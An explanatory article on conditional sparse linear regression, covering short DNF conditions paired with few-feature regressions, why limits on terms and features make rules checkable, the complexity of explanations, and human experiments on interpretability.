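# Learned rules that people can check: limiting the terms in a condition and the features in a regression

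## What is a sparse rule with a short condition?

A sparse rule with a short condition is a predictive model small enough for a person to read in full. The condition is a yes/no test on a case's attributes. If a case passes, the regression predicts a number for it using a weighted sum of a few measured quantities; otherwise, the model makes no prediction. Learning theorists call the task of finding the condition and the regression from data conditional linear regression, or conditional sparse linear regression when the weighted sum may use only a few quantities.

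Statisticians have fitted weighted sums to data for two centuries, and computer scientists have studied how to learn logical conditions from examples since the 1980s. The newer idea is to search for a weighted sum and a condition together, and to let the condition leave out most of the population. Limits on the size of each keep the rule readable for the people who have to check it, such as doctors or auditors. They also affect how much data and computing time the search needs, and how accurate the rule can be.

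### A rule for hospital patients

*Conditional Linear Regression* (Calderon, Juba and colleagues, 2018) explains the task using a hospital's records on lung cancer. Each record holds yes/no facts about a patient (adult, city dweller), measured risk factors (rate of smoking, radiation exposure) and the quantity to predict, such as the patient's chance of developing cancer within ten years. The rule below is invented for such records. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and have no medical meaning.

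The rule applies to a patient who is

- over 60 and a smoker, or
- a city dweller and from a family with a history of lung cancer, or
- a former asbestos worker and not physically active.

For such a patient,

ten-year risk in percent = 0.4 × cigarettes per day + 0.5 × yearly radiation dose in millisieverts.

A 67-year-old villager who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and receives 6 millisieverts a year satisfies the condition because he or she is over 60 and smokes, so there is no need to check family history or asbestos. The predicted risk is 0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 6 = 11 percent.

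The rule does not cover a 45-year-old city dweller who smokes 10 cigarettes a day, receives 4 millisieverts, has no family history of lung cancer and never worked with asbestos. This patient fails the smoking line on age, the city line on family history and the asbestos line on occupation. A careless user could still put the numbers into the formula and get 6 percent, but the weights were fitted to other people and there is no evidence that they hold here. If the same patient did have a family history of lung cancer, the rule would apply and predict the same 6 percent, because family history is not a term in the formula and affects only whether the rule applies.

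### Two limits on the condition

A literal is a yes/no attribute or its negation, such as "smoker" or "not physically active". A term is an "and" of literals, and each line of the patient condition is one term. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of terms, so it is true when at least one term is true. The "or" lets one condition join groups that have little in common. Hainline, Juba and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Sparse $\ell_p$-norm Regression With Optimal Probability*, mention Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease concentrated in two distinct populations, Eastern European Jews and French Canadians. A study of the disease needs an "or" to define its group. People may also find DNF natural. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant made the casual observation that "humans appear to like using it".

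There are two similarly named ways to limit the size of a DNF. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2011) defines a k-DNF as having at most k literals in each term and a k-term DNF as having at most k terms. From here on, k always stands for the length of a term and g for the number of terms, which some papers write as r or t. The patient condition is a 2-DNF and also a 3-term DNF.

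A condition can be long even when k is small. Suppose the hospital records 50 yes/no attributes. Each gives two literals, so there are 100 one-literal terms. A two-literal term uses two different attributes, because under the usual definition, as in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020), an attribute can appear only once in a term. There are 1,225 pairs of attributes and four ways to choose which attributes in a pair to negate, if any, which makes 4,900 two-literal terms. That is 5,000 terms in all, and a 2-DNF can contain any selection of them.

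Many such selections contain redundant terms. For instance, if a selection already includes "smoker", adding "smoker and over 60" covers no additional patients. But a selection without redundant terms can still be very long. The 2-DNF made of all 1,225 terms that pair two of the fifty attributes without negation needs every term, because a patient with exactly the two attributes in a term satisfies no other term. At forty terms to a page, it fills about thirty pages. This 2-DNF can be shortened to "at least two of the fifty", but if you remove half of the pairs at random, the rest almost certainly have no short description.

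A small g alone does not keep the condition short either, because a single term could list all 50 attributes. Limiting both g and k means the condition has at most g × k literals, which is six in the patient rule.

The regression needs only one limit. A linear predictor has a coefficient for each of d measured quantities, or features, and it is s-sparse when at most s coefficients are nonzero. If the hospital measures 20 quantities, the patient rule sets 18 coefficients to zero, so s = 2. *Conditional Linear Regression for Heterogeneous Covariances* (Juba and Liang, 2021) includes a fixed starting value, or intercept, by giving every case an extra feature that always equals 1.

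The split between attributes and features is partly a matter of choice. The attribute "over 60", for example, is a measurement, age, with a cut-off. Calderon and colleagues note that cut-offs can turn any measurement into yes/no attributes, and that a yes/no attribute can also serve as a feature in the regression. But ten cut-offs for each of 20 measurements already make 200 attributes.

### Coverage and conditional loss

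Two numbers describe how well a rule does. Coverage, written μ, is the probability that a random case satisfies the condition. Suppose in a random sample of 1,000 patients, 60 satisfy the smoking term, 50 the city term and 30 the asbestos term, and 20 of these patients satisfy two terms. Then 120 patients satisfy the condition, so the coverage is about 0.12.

Conditional loss is the average prediction error among only the covered patients. If the 67-year-old's recorded risk is 13 percent, the prediction of 11 is off by 2 points, which counts as 2 under absolute loss and 4 under squared loss. If the formula is off by 2 points on average for the 120 covered patients and would be off by 15 for the other 880, the conditional loss is 2, although the average over everyone would be above 13.

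A low conditional loss means little without a minimum coverage requirement. Two coefficients are usually enough to fit any two patients exactly, so a condition that covered only two people could reach zero loss and be useless for a third. Huang and Juba (2025), who study a related problem with yes/no predictions in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces*, also require a minimum coverage to exclude the empty set and keep the selected group statistically meaningful. They add that the advantage over an ordinary model may vanish when the selected group is most of the population.

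| Symbol | Meaning | Patient rule |
|---|---|---|
| n | yes/no attributes on record | 50 |
| d | real-valued features on record | 20 |
| k | most literals in a term | 2 |
| g | most terms in the condition | 3 |
| s | most features with a nonzero coefficient | 2 |
| μ | coverage | 0.12 |
| m | examples | 1,000 |
| ε | loss | 2 points on average |

### Why predict for only part of a population?

A relationship can be strong in one group but undetectable in the whole population. The standard example in this literature is a study by Rosenfeld, Graham and colleagues (2015), in *MIAT*, on predicting upper gastrointestinal cancer from patient data. They argued that the usual methods for choosing attributes weigh all values of an attribute equally, and so may drop an attribute when only a few of its values strongly indicate the disease. Their algorithm looks for thresholds that separate out those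 few values. It gave significantly better accuracy and sensitivity than traditional attribute selection on both the cancer data and a standard Hungarian heart disease data set. As Juba and Liang summarize the study, some attributes were significant risk factors for gastrointestinal cancer in certain subpopulations, but not in the population overall.

In a follow-up paper, *Using Discretization for Extending the Set of Predictive Features*, Rosenfeld, Illuz and colleagues (2018) illustrate the idea with invented numbers. Of 1,000 people, 100 smoke more than three cigarettes a day, and 95 of them develop cancer, while the rate among the other 900 is not elevated. The researchers suggest that a standard method, which picks cut-offs by how much they reduce entropy (a measure of uncertainty about who has cancer), would overlook such a small group. That seems wrong for these numbers. If 5 percent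 of the other 900 develop cancer, a cut at three cigarettes halves the entropy, from 0.58 to 0.29 bits, so the method would hardly miss it.

A single regression over all patients can hide a weaker effect in a small group. Suppose risk rises by one point per millisievert among 100 patients and not at all among 900 others whose doses follow the same distribution. A regression line through all 1,000 then has a slope of 0.1, which is a tenth of the effect in the small group and easy to mistake for noise. If risk instead fell by a ninth of a point per millisievert among the 900, the overall slope would be zero.

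The cancer study supports the premise of conditional regression more than the method, because its algorithm selects attributes for a predictive model and does not produce a DNF with a regression attached. Juba and Liang also cite some evidence from outside medicine, in experiments where parts of standard regression data sets fit their own linear models significantly better than the best model for the whole set.

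Older methods for mixed populations solve different problems. Robust statistics protects a model of the majority from a minority of outliers, but here the points that don't fit may be most of the data. Mixture models fit several regression lines that together explain nearly everyone, but they don't include a rule for choosing which line applies to a new patient. List learning, which produces a short list of candidate predictors, also lacks such a rule. Juba and Liang point out that without the DNF condition, nobody can tell which of several models to use on new data. The condition can be checked for a new patient because it depends only on attributes known before the outcome.

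### The learning task

Brendan Juba, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, introduced the task in *Conditional Sparse Linear Regression* (Juba, 2017). The paper was released as a preprint in 2016 and published at the 2017 conference on Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science. In its introduction, Juba cites the cancer finding and argues that such rules may help people understand their data, apart from any gain in accuracy.

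Each example is a triple (x, y, z). Here x is a list of n yes/no values, y is a list of d real numbers and z is the real number to predict. The examples come from an unknown distribution, about which Juba assumes only that a good rule exists: some k-DNF c\* and some s-sparse list of coefficients a\* with

$$\Pr[c^*(x)=1]\ \ge\ \mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\big[\,|\langle a^*,y\rangle - z|\le \epsilon \;\big|\; c^*(x)=1\,\big]=1 .$$

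The expression ⟨a\*, y⟩ is the weighted sum, and the vertical bar before c\* means "among the cases that satisfy the condition". In words, c\* covers at least a μ fraction of the population, and the regression is within ε of the truth for all of them. The learner knows neither c\* nor a\*. From m examples it must find a k-DNF c and s-sparse coefficients a that do nearly as well, up to a small tolerance γ:

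$$\Pr[c(x)=1]\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\big[\,|\langle a,y\rangle - z|\le \epsilon \;\big|\; c(x)=1\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\gamma .$$

With μ = 0.12, an ε of 3 percentage points and γ = 0.1, the learned rule must cover at least 10.8 percent of patients and be within 3 points for at least 90 percent of those it covers. Any rule that meets these two bounds is acceptable, even if it differs from c\* and a\*, so a successful run does not show that its condition is the "real" boundary of a group.

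The examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so one patient's record doesn't help predict which patient comes next. The learner must succeed with probability at least 1−δ, which leaves at most a δ chance that an unrepresentative sample makes it fail. It must also run in polynomial time, meaning that for fixed k and s the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, d, 1/μ, 1/γ and log(1/δ). In learning theory, this standard goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984).

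The requirement that c\* and a\* fit every covered case is strict, because one patient with a very unusual outcome is enough to break it. Hainline and colleagues instead bound the average loss among covered cases. Their version allows the learner's loss to exceed the target by an approximation factor, which much of the later work tries to reduce.

Juba's formal statement fixes k and s but doesn't limit g, the number of terms. Juba proves that an algorithm can meet the guarantee, but the algorithm starts with every term of k literals and deletes only those that the data contradict, so the condition it returns can have a great many terms. A rule can satisfy the theorem and still have a condition too long for anyone to read through. Hainline and colleagues treat the number of terms as a separate parameter, and they get a better approximation factor when a condition with few terms exists.

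## Why do few terms and few features make a rule easier to check?

A doctor who reads "11 percent" for the 67-year-old villager has to read the condition to check whether the rule covers this patient, and the regression to check where the 11 percent comes from. Each extra literal in the condition and each extra nonzero coefficient in the regression adds to that work. If either part is too long to read, the doctor has to take the prediction on trust.

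Researchers who design these methods want both the condition and the regression to be small so that people can understand them. Hainline and colleagues consider their guarantee for conditions with few terms particularly strong when the condition is small enough "to be reasonably interpretable by a human user". Juba and Li (2020), in *More Accurate Learning of k-DNF Reference Classes*, write that a formula for human inspection "must be small to be useful". They add that people have widely presumed DNFs to be easy to interpret, but cite a study that supports this only for small ones. For the regression, Huang and Juba (2025), in *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution*, typically allow about two nonzero weights "so that a human can understand the decision process". None of the three papers tests these claims on people.

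### Why one short part is not enough

In selective regression, the regression can be short even when the condition isn't. The method fits one predictor, perhaps with just two features, to all the data and then makes no prediction wherever its confidence is low. But as Hainline and colleagues point out, a confidence score doesn't necessarily give a "nice description" of the region where the method predicts. A doctor can still tell whether the method covers a particular patient, since the software either returns a number or doesn't. But the doctor can't work out in advance which patients it covers, or notice if the group contains hardly any women.

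Hainline and colleagues compared their rules with selective regression on four standard data sets. Their rules had lower error on one data set. On the other three, the rules generally had lower error when they covered less than half of the data, and somewhat higher error when they covered more. Hainline and colleagues say the main advantage of their method is the 2-DNF that describes the group, rather than the accuracy.

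In the rules that Huang and Juba learn, the prediction is also easier to check than membership in the group. The classifier uses about two features, but the group is a halfspace, meaning all cases for which a weighted sum of the measurements is zero or more. Nothing limits the number of weights in that sum. One of their data sets, on breast cancer, has 30 measurements, so confirming by hand that a patient is in the group can take 30 multiplications, compared with two for the prediction. Their algorithm guarantees that the group contains the patient in question, but the doctor can't see who else is in it, and the outcomes of those other patients are the evidence for the prediction.

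Now suppose the condition is short but the regression uses all 20 features. The doctor still knows exactly who the rule covers, and each coefficient still shows how much the prediction changes when one feature changes and the rest stay the same. But the doctor can less easily see what produced a particular prediction. With two features, the 11 percent is 8 points from cigarettes and 3 from radiation. With 20, it may be the net result of large positive and negative contributions, and the doctor has to work through the whole sum to find out which features matter for this patient.

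Long formulas also require more data entry. Rudin (2018) makes this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* about COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. If people mistype 1 percent of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake. The patient rule needs at most six attributes and two measurements, so about 8 percent of its forms would contain a mistake. If it used all 20 measurements, the figure would be 23 percent.

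Rudin also appeals to a limit from psychology, that people can handle at most seven plus or minus two "cognitive entities" at once. One of the two papers cited for this, by Cowan, has the number four in its title. The patient rule has six literals and two coefficients, and these eight items are within the first limit but well over the second. Neither limit is much help in judging how easy the rule is to check, because both concern what people can hold in mind, and a doctor with the rule on paper can deal with one line at a time.

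### What each check costs

If someone points out a term that is true for a case, a reader needs at most k lookups to confirm that the condition covers the case, however many terms the condition has. For the 67-year-old, the reader needs two lookups.

Checking a case the rule doesn't cover takes more work, because the doctor has to show that every term is false. For the 45-year-old city dweller this takes four lookups, because the smoking and asbestos terms fail on their first literal and the city term on its second. The maximum is g × k, or six. A colleague can then confirm the result from three facts, one false literal for each term. The rule leaves out 88 percent of patients, so this is the check people will need most often, and each added term makes it longer.

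A reader can also find the smallest change that would make the rule cover a case, by counting the false literals in each term and taking the term with the fewest. The rule would cover the 45-year-old if the patient either were over 60 or had a family history of lung cancer. The patient can't change either fact, so this kind of answer explains the rule's boundary but isn't advice.

The smallest change that takes a case out is harder to find, because it has to make every term false. Consider a 67-year-old smoker who lives in a city, has a family history of lung cancer and never worked with asbestos. Two terms are true and have no literal in common, so at least two facts must change. For example, the patient could stop smoking and move to the country. If both terms had contained "smoker", stopping would have been enough. A systematic search tries every way of choosing one literal per term to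 make false, discards contradictory combinations and counts how many facts each remaining combination would change. Three terms of two literals give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and g terms of at most k literals give at most k^g.

The table compares the patient rule with the 1,225-term condition that pairs up all fifty attributes, attached to the same regression.

| Check | Most work | Patient rule | 1,225 terms |
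|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a case is covered, given a true term | k literals | 2 | 2 |
| Confirm that a case is not covered | gk literals | 6 | 2,450 |
| Recompute the prediction | s products | 2 | 2 |
| Find the smallest change that brings a case in | gk literals | 6 | 2,450 |
| Find the smallest change that takes a case out | k^g picks | 8 | 2^1,225 |
| Test every term separately | g tests | 3 | 1,225 |

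Some questions need both parts of the rule, such as how the 67-year-old villager's risk would change if he or she stopped smoking. The regression alone gives 0.5 × 6 = 3 percent, a drop of 8 points. But a villager who doesn't smoke fails the first two terms, so the rule no longer makes a prediction unless the asbestos term is true.

### Testing one term at a time

Each term describes a group that a person can examine on its own. In the sample of 1,000 patients, 30 satisfy the asbestos term. Suppose the formula is off by 5 points on average for these 30 and by 1 point for the other 90 covered patients. The average over all 120 is then 2 points, which matches the conditional loss stated for the rule, even though the formula works badly for the asbestos group. Someone who computed the average separately for each of the three terms would see the problem, and the hospital could drop the asbestos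 term.

Checking the terms against data only works if each term covers enough patients. If a condition had 200 terms and covered 120 patients, at least 80 of the terms would cover only patients that other terms also cover. The data could provide very little evidence about whether those terms belong in the condition.

Experts can also test terms against what they know. For example, a doctor might ask why the asbestos term requires a patient to be inactive. Inactivity may raise the risk, or these patients may be inactive because their lungs are already damaged. In the second case, the doctor might accept the term for prediction but refuse to tell patients that exercise would help.

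Juba and Li print a rule from loan data that shows how this can go. It labels a loan as good if

- the borrower has a loan history of more than ten years, has a job and has a total payment below 10,000, or
- the loan has grade A, is for a car and runs for 60 months, or
- the borrower has a credit score in the 800 range and a mortgage, and the status of the loan is "fully paid".

The last line should make a loan officer suspicious, because normally nobody knows that a loan is fully paid until it has ended, so the line can't help in deciding whether to grant one. Juba and Li give the rule as an example of the format, and it is meant to describe a classifier's output rather than to approve loans. But a reader can find the odd literal among nine in a few seconds, and could easily miss it among nine hundred.

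### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

A hospital with a long condition could leave these checks to a computer. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, study how much computing time that takes when the computer has full access to the model. One of the models they analyse is the decision set, a set of terms with a default answer for any case that satisfies none of them. The patient condition is a decision set whose default is "not covered". They consider four kinds of explanation:

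- A local abductive explanation is a set of facts about one case that fixes the answer, whatever the other facts are.
- A local contrastive explanation is a set of facts about one case that could change the answer if they were different.
- A global abductive explanation is a pattern of facts that guarantees a given answer for every case that fits it.
- A global contrastive explanation is a pattern of facts that rules out a given answer for every case that fits it.

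For decision sets in general, finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard for all four kinds, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest selection that includes at least one member of every set in a collection. Each set becomes a term, and the starting case has all the attributes. The smallest change that takes this case out of the condition is then a smallest hitting set. The search is the same as for the city smoker, but with many more terms and much more overlap between them.

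Ordyniak and colleagues prove that explanations remain hard to find when terms have at most three literals, even if an explanation only has to contain nothing superfluous and need not be the smallest. A long list of short terms may be true for every possible case, and then no facts are needed to explain why a patient is covered. An algorithm that could always find an explanation with nothing superfluous would therefore also decide whether a 3-DNF is always true, which is a known hard problem. With two literals per term, deciding whether the list is always true becomes easy. Finding the smallest change that stops the rule from covering a case is still hard, because it amounts to the vertex cover problem on graphs.

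Ordyniak and colleagues show that limiting the number of terms makes all four problems fixed-parameter tractable, meaning the running time is some function of g multiplied by a fixed power of the input size. One reason the limit helps is that an attribute can appear plain, negated or not at all in each term, so three terms allow only 27 roles, and attributes with the same role are largely interchangeable. The function of g from their general proof is enormous, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a fast program. The patient rule can be checked without one, because it mentions only six attributes and a computer can go through all 64 combinations.

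Short terms can also make the contrastive problem for a single case easier, as long as a small change exists. If terms have at most k literals and the change involves at most x facts, Ordyniak and colleagues find the smallest change in time proportional to k^x times the square of the size of the decision set. To make a case stop meeting the condition, their algorithm finds a term that is still true, tries changing each of its literals in turn, and repeats this until every term is false or it has made x changes. With k = 2 and x = 3, there are at most eight branches to follow to the end, even if the condition has a thousand terms.

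Decision trees are easier in this respect. A polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest contrastive explanation for any tree, and Ordyniak and colleagues regard the contrast with "seemingly simpler" decision sets as their most striking result. A tree has a branch for each way of reaching "not covered" as well as "covered", while a DNF lists only the ways of being covered, so the ways of not being covered have to be worked out.

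These are worst-case results about computers, and a doctor rarely needs the smallest possible explanation, but the results agree with the count of lookups. Most of the hard questions stay hard when only k is limited but become manageable when g is limited. That is a reason to be wary of algorithms such as Juba's original one, which keeps k small but doesn't limit the number of terms.

### Models that are their own explanation

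The more common practice is to keep a complex model and fit a second, simpler model to explain its outputs, which is called a post hoc explanation. Rudin argues against this for high-stakes decisions. If the explanation always agreed with the original model, it could replace it. So an explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, a user can't tell whether a given explanation is among the 10 percent that are wrong. Someone who finds an error also has two models to troubleshoot.

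Juba and Li use DNFs as explanations of this kind and provide some figures. For three classifiers trained on the loan data, they learned 3-DNFs that describe when the classifier gives a particular label. The classifier gave that label for 82.5 to 83.5 percent of the loans that the formulas covered, so the explanations were wrong for about one covered loan in six. Explanations made of a single "and" term were right about 96 percent of the time, but they covered only 8 to 11 percent of the loans, compared with 21 to 35 percent for the 3-DNFs. The condition of a conditional regression can't be wrong in this way, because it defines the region where the model applies rather than approximating it.

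An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two factors can look as if it uses race. The accusation is hard to settle because COMPAS is secret. Rudin thinks bias would be much easier to detect and debate if the model were open to inspection.

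People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A doctor whose patient has breathed diesel fumes at work for years can see that the patient rule doesn't include them, and can treat 11 percent as probably too low.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) summarises the usual defence of post hoc explanations, which is that they work with any model, so there is no need to sacrifice accuracy. Rudin replies that for structured data with meaningful features, using an interpretable model often means no significant loss of accuracy. The main example is a model of three rules, found by an algorithm called CORELS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.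 On data from Broward County in Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Since all three rules lead to the same prediction, the model is a 3-term 2-DNF, if each range of ages or offences counts as one attribute. However, this example covers only one data set and one competing model, and Rudin concedes that some applications may turn out to need a black box.

Another reply, from *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), is that people who depend on an old or inaccessible system can't redesign it, so they can only get an explanation added afterwards. This seems right, but it doesn't justify building the next system the same way. The paper also cites Bell and colleagues, who found that in two areas of public policy, interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes. This finding is harder to square with Rudin's position,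 though Bell and colleagues still stress the importance of interpretable models where the stakes are high.

Rudin would like the law to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Conditional regression complicates such comparisons because it may match a black box on 12 percent of patients and make no predictions for the rest. A hospital could reasonably use the short rule for the patients it covers and a complex model, with whatever explanations are available, for everyone else.

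### Short rules that still mislead

All the counts above treat a literal as one item, whatever it means. Hainline and colleagues made yes/no attributes for their tests on standard data sets by splitting measurements at the median and the quartiles. A term over such attributes might be "above the median on one measurement and in the bottom quarter on another". Anyone can check whether a case satisfies it, but to judge whether it makes sense you have to know what the measurements are and where the cut-offs fall. The cut-offs also depend on the sample, so a patient in the top quarter at one hospital may be in the middle at another. A literal can even stand for an entire model. The condition "the hospital's neural network rates this patient as high-risk" has g = 1 and k = 1 but explains nothing. Rudin accepts a version of this limit, saying that sparsity is useful when the features mean something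 but makes no sense for the pixels of an image.

Coefficients are easy to misread when features are correlated. A reader who sees 0.4 × cigarettes per day will probably conclude that each daily cigarette adds 0.4 points of risk. Suppose each one really adds 0.2, each daily gram of alcohol adds 0.1, and the patients the rule covers drink, on average, 2 grams more for every extra cigarette they smoke. A regression that leaves out alcohol then gives cigarettes a coefficient of 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The regression predicts well on average for patients like these. But if someone smokes ten fewer cigarettes a day and drinks as before, their risk falls by 2 points, not the 4 that the coefficient suggests.

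Limiting the number of features makes this mistake more likely, because a coefficient can include the effects of whatever the regression leaves out. But the limit also prevents a different mistake, which can happen when two features are nearly identical. Coefficients of 0.4 and 0 then give almost the same predictions as 1.0 and −0.6, but the second pair makes a harmful exposure look protective. A regression limited to one of the two features can't produce the second pair.

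The condition can also distort the coefficients. A covered patient who doesn't smoke cigarettes must satisfy the city term or the asbestos term. If a family history of lung cancer or past work with asbestos raises the risk by itself, the non-smokers in the group have an unusually high risk, and the regression will tend to understate the effect of smoking. This doesn't make the predictions worse for covered patients, but a doctor shouldn't read the coefficients as the effects of treatment or of a change in habits, because they describe differences within a group that the condition selected.

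A readable rule can still be wrong. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears in some images and refers to the type of x-ray machine. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but concedes that a post hoc explanation would have too. A reader would see the term "portable machine" in a rule, but would also need to know that hospitals tend to use these machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the term may fail at a hospital with different practices.

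In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin and colleagues had the knowledge and the time to act on what they read. On a fixed data set, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1 percent in performance. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and discarding false assumptions about how the data arose. A busy doctor, by contrast, sees only the finished rule, and only once. If its terms sound plausible, the doctor may have no reason to object, even though a rule with quite different terms might fit the same records about as well. Only a test on new patients would show which of the two rules fails.

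## Do people check shorter rules better in experiments?

The counts of lookups and products above are for a reader who follows every step without a mistake. Experiments with people only partly support the case for short rules. People work through shorter lists of rules faster, and they predict a regression's output better when they see two coefficients rather than eight. But shorter lists haven't consistently made people's answers more accurate, and a short, visible regression made people no better at using its predictions or noticing its mistakes.

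### What slows people down in a list of rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect people who apply decision sets, the lists of independent rules that Ordyniak and colleagues analysed. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and ran six experiments with 150 people each. The rules described what aliens like to eat in three experiments and which drugs treat an alien's symptoms in the other three. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or grumpy in rainy weather, wants dairy or vegetables. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

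Each participant answered three types of question:

- Simulation: which meal or drug do the rules allow for this alien?
- Verification: does a suggested meal or drug agree with the rules?
- Counterfactual: would the suggestion change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, if one fact about the alien were different?

The table shows how much longer people took when each kind of complexity rose from its lowest to its highest level in the experiments. The figures are calculated from Lage and colleagues' regression estimates, which use only the times for correct answers.

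| What increased | Range | Extra seconds, drugs | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the list | 2 to 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Items in each line's output | 2 to 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | 24 | 24 |
| Appearances of the relevant facts | 2 to 5 | 6 | 3 |

New concepts have a clear effect in both settings, and the effect of repeated facts is too small to distinguish from chance in either. The p-values for the two kinds of length are below the researchers' threshold for statistical significance only in the drug experiment, although the paper describes these effects as significant only for meals. The threshold is about 0.0008 because the researchers correct for the 66 tests in the table of results.

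A line in these lists corresponds roughly to a term in a condition, so the first row is evidence about g. People took about a second longer for each extra line. At that rate, a reader would need more than twenty minutes to check the 1,225-term hospital condition, although nobody in the experiment saw more than ten lines. The experiment provides no evidence about k, because Lage and colleagues didn't vary how many facts a line requires. They thought people could scan that part of a line quickly. A small g should help most when someone has to establish that no line applies, but the counterfactual questions didn't test this, because the alien always matched a different line after the change.

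None of the four kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they suspect that people made up for harder rules by taking longer. A doctor with a full waiting room may not take that extra time.

The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and they made more mistakes. The estimates imply that someone who gets 95 percent of the simulation questions right would get roughly 80 percent of the counterfactual ones right. So people may apply a rule correctly but still make mistakes when working out how a different fact would change the answer.

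A new concept in these experiments is a combination of facts that may appear in several lines. Some lists named each combination and defined it separately, while others wrote it out in full wherever it occurred. Lage and colleagues expected names to help, but people took 13 seconds longer with named concepts in the drug experiment and 8 seconds longer in the meal experiment. In a technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), they explain that every concept affected the answer, so participants couldn't skip any definitions.

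So shortening a condition by inventing names may not make it easier to check. If the hospital replaced "smoker and not physically active" with "unhealthy lifestyle", the condition would have fewer literals, but readers would have to look up what the new term means. The extra effort is probably smaller for terms that readers already know, such as "diabetic" for a doctor. Lage and colleagues list familiarity among the factors that later experiments should vary.

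The participants whose answers counted were also better at logic than most people who signed up. Everyone had two chances to get a set of three practice questions right. The researchers dropped those who failed, along with six people who spent more than five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) did find that size affects accuracy in an earlier experiment, which tested several ways of presenting a credit scoring model (*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*). Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) summarise the results in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*: with larger models, people gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. They add that the study doesn't report whether the participants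 knew anything about the subject, so some of the difficulty may have come from unfamiliar material.

### Two coefficients or eight

For regressions, the main evidence comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, who estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with help from a linear model. One version of the model has two features:

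price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

The other version keeps these coefficients and adds six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Each participant saw only one version, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For the typical apartments, the researchers chose cases where both versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

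In the first experiment, 1,250 people each looked at ten typical apartments and then two unusual ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group estimated the prices without a model.

People guessed the model's predictions best when they saw two coefficients. The test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other three groups that had a model, a large effect. In the second experiment, 750 new participants did the same tasks with prices reduced to typical US levels, and the effect was about as large.

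People who saw eight coefficients did worst, even worse than those who saw none, possibly because the formula confused them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. This is good evidence for keeping s small in a regression that people will read, although it doesn't show at what number between two and eight people start to do worse.

Understanding the model better didn't help people use it better. For typical apartments, people shown a model with two visible coefficients departed from its prediction about as much as people shown one with eight hidden coefficients. On average, both groups would have made more accurate predictions by copying the model. The researchers designed the first experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between the groups, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

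The third experiment measured how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. Its 1,000 participants made their first estimates before learning that there was a model, and revised them afterwards. The researchers divided the change in each person's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 scores 0.5. The scores for the short visible model and the long hidden one did not differ significantly.

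**Noticing mistakes.** One of the unusual apartments has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, and predicts a price of about $1.5 million. People who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who didn't. The published figures for the first experiment imply that their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the inflated price. This gap is small, but it also appeared in the second experiment. Whether the model had two features or eight made no significant difference.

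In the third experiment, where people first made their own estimates, the gap disappeared. The researchers considered two explanations. People who see a formula may be so busy with the numbers that they overlook the odd combination of rooms, or they may correctly guess the model's high prediction and then stay close to the number they just wrote down.

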